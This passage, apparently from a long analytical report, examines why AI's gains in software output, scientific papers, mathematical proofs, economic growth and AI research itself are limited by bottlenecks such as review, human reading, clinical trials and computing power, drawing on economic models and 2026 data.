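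More software has also reached the app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the agents arrived to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, and Google's Android store recovered modestly after years of decline. Yet the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. These trends have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

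### Why the gain shrinks

A limit in review can explain only part of the decline from 741% more code to no more downloads. With supervised agents, the gain is already down to 65% when the developer opens a pull request, so most of the decline happens before a colleague sees the work. With autocomplete, the gain is 11% in pull requests opened and 10% in releases, so almost none of it is lost between those stages. Developers have to check an agent's code before they pass it on, and their attention may well be the limit there, but hiring more reviewers wouldn't help with that.

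Supervised agents raise the number of pull requests by 65% but the number of releases by only 20%, and a shortage of reviewers could contribute to that drop. He et al. document such a shortage in detail. The company in their study kept merging code anyway, with the same low revert rate, which suggests that review limits output only to the extent that a company insists on it. A company could test this by giving randomly chosen teams more reviewers or better AI review and counting their releases.

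Weak demand fits the app stores better. People have limited time for apps, and a search page has few places near the top. When the supply of apps doubles but people's attention doesn't, the average new app gets fewer users, just as faster starts at one traffic light achieve little when the next street is full. But the new apps may also be worse, and Demirer and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Their data cover barely a year of agents, and new software often takes longer than that to gain users. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, where demand may be much further from its limit.

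Some of the decline probably comes from how output is measured. AI tends to write wordy code, so line counts exaggerate the gain. Release counts could understate it, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts once, and a team that releases monthly makes twelve releases a year however fast its developers work. Neither study measures what the software is worth to its users. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests that added features rose 2.1 times per developer and those that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times. The records don't show whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for new ones that AI had introduced.

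## Scientific papers and proofs: more results and the same number of readers

Scientific results, like software, involve several groups of people. Researchers choose a question, answer it and write a paper. Moderators or reviewers check the paper, and other scientists have to read it before they can build on it. AI has greatly sped up the authors' work, but checking and reading still depend largely on people, and there are not many more of them than before.

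### The toll booth

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI is likely to increase the number of papers without a matching increase in scientific progress. They point out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed level or slowed. They compare faster production to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the delay (quoted in The Transmitter).

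Work that passes through several stages in series can go no faster than the slowest stage, so producing papers faster would not raise throughput if reading them is the bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to make things worse, because more papers also bring more errors and overload the people who should catch them.

*Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two US senators, lists four findings about scientific progress. Park and others analysed millions of papers and patents and found that a shrinking share were disruptive, meaning that later work cites them instead of what came before. Nobel Prizes increasingly go to discoveries that are decades old. The supply of new concepts and terms has stagnated since the early 2000s. In surveys, scientists rate recent advances as about as important as those of earlier decades, although far more people and money went into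 the recent ones.

Each of these measures has weaknesses. If the number of papers doubles and the disruptive share halves, science still produces as many disruptive papers as before. Critics of Park's study have also blamed faulty data for the decline. The delay in Nobel Prizes is ambiguous too, because the committees award a fixed number each year and winners would wait longer if deserving discoveries came faster.

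A bigger difficulty is that the gap between production and progress opened before AI was in wide use, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. The historical figures fit two explanations. Science may have a bottleneck, such as reviewers' limited time, or discoveries may be getting harder, so that each one takes more work than the last. In the second case, faster researchers would help a great deal.

Kapoor and Narayanan's direct evidence about AI is about the quality of papers. They collected errors in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. A typical mistake was to test a model on data used to train it, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. They also cite a review by Roberts and others of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which produced a clinically useful tool. These are older uses of AI, as a method of analysis, and today's models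 could catch some of the same mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend funding tools to do that.

### More papers on fewer topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a 2024 preprint that Nature published in 2026, Hao, Evans and colleagues studied AI's effect on whole fields. They used one AI model to identify papers in six scientific fields that relied on AI, and another to measure how those papers affected the range of research.

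According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the preprint, scientists who adopted AI published 67% more papers, received three times as many citations and became team leaders four years earlier. Meanwhile, topics and methods became less diverse, and research shifted towards problems with plentiful data and away from new questions and theory.

The commentary *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out that all these findings are associations. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt AI sooner and would have published more anyway. That explains the narrowing less well. But scientists may be crowding into data-rich topics because those topics are yielding results, and may leave when the results stop. The preprint predates the AI agents that can now carry out much of a research project, which may choose topics differently.

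### Two papers a month

arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), relies on volunteer moderators to screen what comes in. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions took eight years to double and then only two to double again. Those of September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every 4.5 papers.

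In July, arXiv threatened authors with a year's suspension for posting unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). On 1 October it limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation. Rejected papers count towards the limit, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy.

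Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit is easy to avoid because it applies only to the person who submits the paper. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would have different co-authors submit their papers.

A conference rule may also have inflated the October figure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, required authors to put their papers on arXiv before its deadline of 2 November. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, and arXiv's total rose by 1,789 from September to October. Many of the STOC papers would have gone to arXiv without the rule, and some were probably there already, so they can't account for the whole increase. But they may have hidden part of the limit's effect on other submissions.

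arXiv's limit resembles a ramp meter, with the queue now waiting on authors' computers. But it isn't clear that moderation suffers from anything like the capacity drop that ramp meters prevent, so the limit may protect moderators from overload without increasing the number of good papers that get through.

Avasthi objects that how much science enters the record now depends on how many hours volunteers can spare. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight can move from one question to the next in days, and may have more than two sound results a month. The objection seems fair, since a limit on the number of papers stops good ones as readily as bad ones. But without a limit, moderators would have less time to tell good papers from bad.

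### Twice the papers before the same deadline

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives about 800 submissions for each of the two previous editions and predicts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The 1,665 on the list exceed the prediction. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, also grew, from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000 in two years. The last increase came even though ICLR had limited authors to 20 papers each, and newcomers to one.

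Extra changes lengthen the wait in a software team, but a conference has to decide by a fixed date, so extra submissions reduce the attention that each paper gets. Submissions to STOC are due by 2 November, and decisions come out on 1 February, 13 weeks later. The programme committee has 99 people, so 1,665 papers come to about 17 each, whereas 800 would come to about eight. Outside reviewers share the work, but they have papers of their own to write.

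The committee worries that people can now use AI to solve an important problem without understanding the answer or why anyone wanted it. STOC has therefore limited authors to five papers each, made submissions public under their authors' names, and asked for a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the work. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*.

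The video shifts some of the work from reviewers to authors. A reviewer can watch it in half an hour, while checking a long proof may take days. It also adds some effort to each extra submission, much as a road charge adds a cost to each trip. The doubling of submissions suggests that the added effort was small, although there might have been more papers without the video.

AI can also do some of the reviewing. STOC lets reviewers use it to check proofs and search earlier work, as long as they make the final judgement themselves. Public submissions make this easier, because reviewers can give a paper to an AI model without breaching confidentiality. Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* describes an experiment that offered authors AI feedback on their papers for the 2026 conference. Reviewers don't have to find the mistakes that authors fix at this stage.

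Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects AI to improve the speed and quality of reviews. However, *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in Science, describes how careful human checking of AI-generated papers has created bottlenecks and made publishing slower and more expensive. Both can be true if AI speeds up the routine parts of a review but the number of papers to review grows even faster.

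### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics is the strongest case against the toll booth argument. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The annual rate is now 64, which is 16 times the previous record and a far larger increase than any in the traffic or software cases.

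In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI is not mainly solving problems by finding counterexamples.

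On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, fully solved 63% of the 372, and solved special cases of another 27%. Most results took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The problems came from most broad areas of mathematics, so the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found in other sciences doesn't seem to have happened here.

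Mathematicians had wanted these results for decades, which makes them harder to dismiss than a rising number of papers. But the rate can't last on this list, because fewer than 68 of the top 100 problems can still be open. At the current pace, those would last about a year at most, and then mathematicians or their AI models will have to come up with new questions worth answering.

### How proof checkers widen the bottleneck

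A new proof used to need expert referees, who could take months or years to check a long one. If AI had only produced more proofs in ordinary prose, the referees would soon have had a backlog like the software company's. Proof checkers such as Lean prevent much of that backlog.

Lean is a programming language in which a human or AI can write out definitions, a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program then checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. Checking more proofs takes more computers, which are easier to get than more referees.

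The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much work this saves. Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026). Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the problem, because the proof checker would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. Checking the statement is usually a much smaller job than refereeing the proof. One of OpenAI's papers takes 199 pages to prove a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library.

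Some statements need more thought. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, who sometimes worded them ambiguously. Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each ambiguous problem (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A proof checker can't determine which version Erdős meant.

Not every AI result comes with a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's 372 problems, or about 156, have one. They also report that three proofs from the release were withdrawn within days and 14 others needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. Some results are quick to confirm regardless. An AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, on a Sunday afternoon in July, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune.

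Other sciences have nothing quite like Lean. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that a drug works or that medical images were labelled correctly. Many of the errors Kapoor and Narayanan collected were in how researchers handled data. To catch those, a reviewer has to examine the data and code, and sometimes repeat the experiment.

### Reading a machine's proof

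Now that correctness is easier to check, the next bottleneck in mathematics seems to be human understanding. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

His example is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, no practical method can approximate the best solution even slightly better than existing methods do. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. OpenAI's proof had passed the Lean proof checker, but she found the paper unreadable without AI help. It used earlier results without explaining why they applied, and many of its citations were irrelevant. She asked OpenAI's Astra model for two basic properties of the central construction, and it pieced them together from claims scattered through the paper.

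Readers understood solutions sooner when the ideas were familiar. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection that began two days after the release, Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems.

Only a few people may know enough to read a given proof, and they get little credit for explaining it to others. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, complains that mathematicians give the best jobs to those who prove the hardest theorems and look down on exposition. The number of papers is a smaller difficulty. OpenAI's 722 are less than 2% of what arXiv receives in a month. If each took a specialist a month to absorb, the total would be 60 years of work, which the world's mathematicians could share.

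Amdahl's law gives a sense of how much slow reading limits the overall speedup. Suppose a problem used to take five years to solve, a year to referee and a year for other mathematicians to absorb. If AI and Lean make solving and refereeing a thousand times faster, the whole process still takes about a year, so it is only about seven times faster. If AI also explains the proof and halves the reading time, as Moshkovitz's experience suggests it might, the process is about 14 times faster.

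### Which output to count

The number of papers is the easiest output to measure and probably the worst guide to progress. Like lines of code, papers become a less informative measure when AI makes them easy to produce. A researcher can also split one result into three papers, and arXiv's moderators report more thin, narrow papers.

Proved theorems are a better measure for mathematics, especially when they answer questions people asked long before AI could help. By this measure the gain is enormous. But theorems differ in value, and Bessis thinks proving them was never the main point. He quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who held that the product of mathematics is understanding. In one of Bessis's own papers, the main theorem was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions. Counting solved problems would leave out those definitions, even though they later helped him settle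 a well-known conjecture, which would be counted, and other mathematicians built on them in a 700-page book.

Nobody has a good way to count understanding, so it is awkward to use in a forecast. Practical use is easier to observe, but it comes late. Aaronson knew of no direct practical application for any of the 372 results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners compute constantly, but by his rough figure for the improvement, the saving on a billion data points would be around one part in a trillion.

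Aaronson is nevertheless sure that practical uses would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas. He also mentions the alternative of letting AI understand and apply them too. Something like this has begun within mathematics. OpenAI's proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, and four papers in the release cite the 199-page proof. The model could build on these results before people had absorbed them. If AI can do the same when it designs a drug or a chip, slow human reading will limit what people know more than what they can make, although new drugs will still need testing.

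## Forecasts of economic growth and research speed

Mathematics sped up so much partly because a computer can check a proof. Biologists still have to wait for cells to grow, and drug companies to see whether patients recover. A forecast for all of science or a whole economy therefore depends on how much of the work AI can take over and how much the remaining work slows overall progress.

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy vary widely. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He left out any effect on science because he thought large advances there were unlikely within that time. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, which would double an economy in less than three years.

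### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei predicts in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Together, the copies would do as much thinking as at least tens of millions of researchers, yet he expects biology to advance only about ten times faster.

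Amodei bases his factor of ten on the history of a few big discoveries. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, typically a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of biology's progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters a lot. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. This history is decent evidence that better thinking would speed up biology, but it doesn't show that the factor is ten rather than three or thirty, and Amodei calls the number a guess.

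He also names five things that limit what intelligence can do. Cells, animals and machines work at their own pace. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are more theories than accelerators can test. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Human laws and habits change slowly. The fifth limit is the laws of physics, which are fixed.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. The distinction makes sense, even though both would mean a rate at least 100 times today's, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If each experiment takes at least a year, ten years allow a chain of at most ten, and one year allows only one. Extra copies of an AI model can run more chains in parallel, but this doesn't shorten any of them.

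Clinical trials are the slowest part of many such chains. Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting the benefit takes a huge study. The required number of patients falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks a drug could feasibly take about a year. But the vaccines had emergency funding, and the pandemic soon exposed many volunteers to the virus. A trial of a drug against ageing could take decades unless somebody finds an early sign that the drug is working.

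### Weak links

Economists describe bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are poor substitutes. For example, a hospital with unlimited X-ray readings still needs nurses. Economists call such tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits total output.

For two groups of tasks, the standard formula is:

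output^r = a × (first group)^r + b × (second group)^r, with r = (σ − 1) / σ

The weights a and b are fixed. If σ is below 1, r is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as the first group's output grows. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this to calculate what happens if AI makes some tasks unlimited. Let s be the share of all costs that now goes to those tasks. In a competitive market, s is also the first term's share of the sum. Making the tasks unlimited removes that term and leaves 1 − s of the sum:

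(new output)^r = (1 − s) × (old output)^r

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(1/r)

When σ is 0.5, r is −1, and unlimited output from tasks with cost share s multiplies total output by 1 / (1 − s). Total output rises by about 5% if those tasks account for 5% of costs, and doubles if they account for 50%. Amdahl's law gives the same numbers for the speedup of a job when tasks that took up that share of its time become instantaneous.

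The table shows output as a multiple of today's. The 2% row corresponds roughly to software's share of the American economy, and the 33% row to Jones and Tonetti's figure for all cognitive work, which is half of what the economy pays for labour.

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
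| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free office work would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The result depends about as much on the choice of σ as on how many tasks AI can do.

These figures also assume that nothing else changes. The office workers whose jobs AI has taken over don't become nurses or electricians, so the remaining tasks get no extra help. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team with a fixed budget that can move its money to whatever still needs doing. His equations imply a larger gain:

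speed-up of research = (1 − s)^(1/r − 1)

With σ at 0.5, a 5% share now yields an 11% gain and a 50% share yields a factor of four. AI would have to do a great deal, though not everything, to produce a tenfold speed-up like Amodei's. It would need to do unlimited amounts of the tasks that now take up 68% of research spending, or 80% if σ is 0.3.

The model assumes fixed prices, which is more realistic for one laboratory than for a whole field. A single team can spend the money it saves on more animal experiments, but if every team tries this at once, they will bid up the prices of animals, technicians and trial places.

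Benjamin Jones also examines a question from Amodei's essay about how much a little extra intelligence is worth. In his model, making research machines 1% more productive speeds up research by s%, where s is the share of the research budget spent on machines. As the machines improve, that share shrinks, so each further improvement helps less.

### Two forecasts of growth

The calculations so far assume that the output of a fixed set of tasks becomes unlimited at once. Jones and Tonetti also let the set grow over time. In their model, automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, the research improves machines, and the better machines take over more tasks.

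Their σ of 0.3 comes from estimates of how well machines and workers substitute for each other. A review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, and newer studies find 0.4 to 0.7. In the model, these estimates are upper limits on σ because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks when wages rise. The researchers also note that the share of business income spent on computers has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown immensely. If computers had been good substitutes for everything else, that share should have risen.

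The other key number is the pace of automation so far. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in a given year, a method they call heroic. ChatGPT estimated that American businesses had automated 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. From this, the researchers infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum drops to 0.1 points, so the forecast depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates.

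The paper's preliminary version of 29 March 2026 runs the model forward with two settings. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of American business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, every industry's machines improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. The equations no longer describe a real economy once income is infinite, but the results for earlier years still give some indication of the pace. The second setting also starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the actual rate, so it is better read as a thought experiment than as a forecast from today.

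The paper's forecasts have changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, written less than three weeks before the March version, quotes the paper as finding output 4% higher by 2040 and a detectable explosion only after 2100. Bayesian Investor quotes 13% growth in 2040 for the fastest case, while the March version has 9.6%. Growth starts slowly in all of these versions.

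### Automating the limiting tasks

The weak-links argument is much weaker if AI can also do the limiting tasks. Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that chooses the question, designs the experiment, and runs it by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do, rather than a tool for analysing data. In the table, with σ at 0.5, the gain rises from 2 to 20 as the tasks AI can do go from half of all costs to 95%. Each further percentage point adds more than the last, and the gain reaches 100 at 99%.

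Economists who stress weak links accept this arithmetic. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up only when AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Bayesian Investor expects that automation much sooner. They therefore disagree partly about timing, which a formula for the gain from automating a given share of tasks can't settle. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia at night. Better robots might do the wiring, but parents and patients may want a person for the other two even if a machine could do them.

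Firms can also stop doing the task that limits them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the list of tasks never changes, and inventions only provide better ways to perform them. Tilling the soil remains a task whether a farmer uses a spade, an ox or a tractor. Amodei expects AI to get round some limits, for example by developing cell experiments that replace slower ones on live animals. Similarly, a proof checker already does most of a referee's work in mathematics. An elasticity measured on past data could miss such changes, because it reflects how firms worked at the time.

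But reorganising work takes money and time. Agrawal and colleagues compare AI with earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy but brought benefits only after users had rebuilt their working methods around them. They expect the same in laboratories, where scientists will need new expertise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected a 1.4% rise in productivity over the next three. Executives may be poor judges of the future, but their answers about the past are consistent with a slow start.

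Unlike a faster car on a congested road, AI can also generate the revenue to fund new capacity. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. They think this loop already operates inside AI companies. But it depends on construction and power lines, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

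### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is a special case because the AI it produces can do further AI research. Some forecasters expect this to cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even if the numbers of chips and human researchers stay the same.

Whether AI progress accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds research labour, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last. If doubling the total research done so far multiplies the supply of AI labour by 2.3, the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. If the same doubling multiplies the supply by only 1.7, each round of improvement is weaker than the one before.

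Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, research eventually has to wait for the tasks that only people can do, while improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore needs both, and whichever improves more slowly limits its speed.

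He measures each as a return, the number of doublings gained per doubling of total research, so an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1. His best estimate for capability is 3.45, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. His best estimate for efficiency is just above 1, at 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the speed of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49% mostly reflects how little anyone outside the companies knows about it.

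Cunningham and colleagues reach a less favourable result for the present. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Staff surveyed at the company said AI made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold increase in productivity.

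The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people judging their own work. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. AI can speed up research a great deal even below the threshold, though the speed-up then depends on a continuing supply of new chips and staff.

Direct forecasts vary too. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. An AI system might do that without tripling the pace of growth if it still had to wait for chips.

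### Whether computing power is the limit

Researchers test ideas for better AI by training models, which takes a lot of computing. If AI supplies unlimited ideas but the chips stay the same, the ideas may have to wait to be tested. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that such an explosion will happen.

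Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models how an explosion might unfold, starting from AI that can do all AI research. Its main inputs are the initial speed-up, the returns to research, the losses from many researchers working in parallel, and how far software is from its limits. Tadepalli objects that models of this type treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could match the best researcher in the field. He finds this implausible.

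People who doubt the computing limit argue that good researchers need fewer experiments because they choose better ideas, design tests more carefully and learn from small models what would happen in large ones. The elasticity of substitution again measures how far labour can replace computing in this way. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, computing and labour must be good substitutes.

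They did respond that way, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. If the elasticity is above 1, scarce computing can't stop an explosion, although ideas may still become too hard to find.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that research needs experiments close to the size of the best current models, which keep growing. If computing becomes half as expensive but a leading model needs four times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs twice as much as before. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

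Both estimates use the same 27 observations, one per company per year. The same purchases look like substitution if computing got cheaper, but like necessity if experiments got more expensive.

Under the weak-links formula, the gain from adding AI researchers depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If researchers account for a similar share of AI research and the number of chips is fixed, unlimited AI researchers would raise research effort by 50% at a σ of 0.5, not at all at zero, and without limit at 2.58.

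Even with a low elasticity, the ceiling depends on the mix of chips and researchers a company starts with. A company with today's chips and a single slow researcher would gain far more than 50% from adding a million brilliant ones, because that researcher can make little use of the chips. Companies try to balance their spending on the two, but if they are currently short of good researchers, the figure of a third understates how much more labour would help.

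Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu trust the data behind the first one more, but adding the size of the leading AI models changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the estimate's model were right. The second has a worse problem, because they had no figures for research computing and assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training, in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose substitution they wanted to measure. By contrast, a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues is that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

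The later papers do not settle the dispute. Tadepalli excludes the computing needed for experiments from his model, so his 49% applies only if experiments don't become the limiting factor. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that an AI company give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing and compare their progress. An easier option would be to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff or twice the computing.

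### Where the comparison with traffic holds and where it fails

A full computing cluster is much like a full road. Each AI agent that starts an experiment takes chips from the others, so doubling the number of agents mostly lengthens the queue. The agents also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been below 1% at the start, so the crowding is recent. Trial volunteers, telescopes and particle accelerators are also shared capacity, and they are harder to expand.

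The economic models have no equivalent of the capacity drop on roads, in which a queue reduces the flow itself. Tadepalli allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, so that twice the effort yields less than twice the progress, but more effort never yields less progress. Research might have a capacity drop if too many weak papers wear out referees, though nobody has measured this as carefully as traffic engineers have measured motorways.

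The comparison with road traffic fails when people can copy the bottleneck. A city can't add a second Broadway at rush hour, but a software company can run a thousand copies of its test program or its AI reviewer, limited only by what it will pay for computing. Organisations are partly copyable too, since a new firm can start without an old one's approval process, though it still needs the regulator's approval.

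Research projects also differ from cars because some are worth far more than others. Suppose there is room for 100 clinical trials a year and 10 of them lead to a useful drug. If AI picks better candidates and 30 succeed, the number of useful drugs triples with no extra trials, much as buses carry more people than cars in the same road space. Agrawal and colleagues build this into their model of science by multiplying the productivity of four stages, from posing questions to testing the answers. Doubling the productivity of any one stage doubles the total, a much larger gain than the weak-links formula gives. The model fits when better ideas make each test more valuable, but not when they only lengthen the queue of ideas to test.

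A discovery can also increase the research capacity of others, whereas a car that gets through a junction leaves no extra room for the next. Once one laboratory had turned CRISPR into a tool, thousands of others could use it at the same time. AI companies may use up some of this benefit. A better training method reduces the compute an experiment needs, but Whitfill and Wu point out that it improves the leading models in the same proportion. If useful experiments have to keep up with those models, a company can run no more of them than before.
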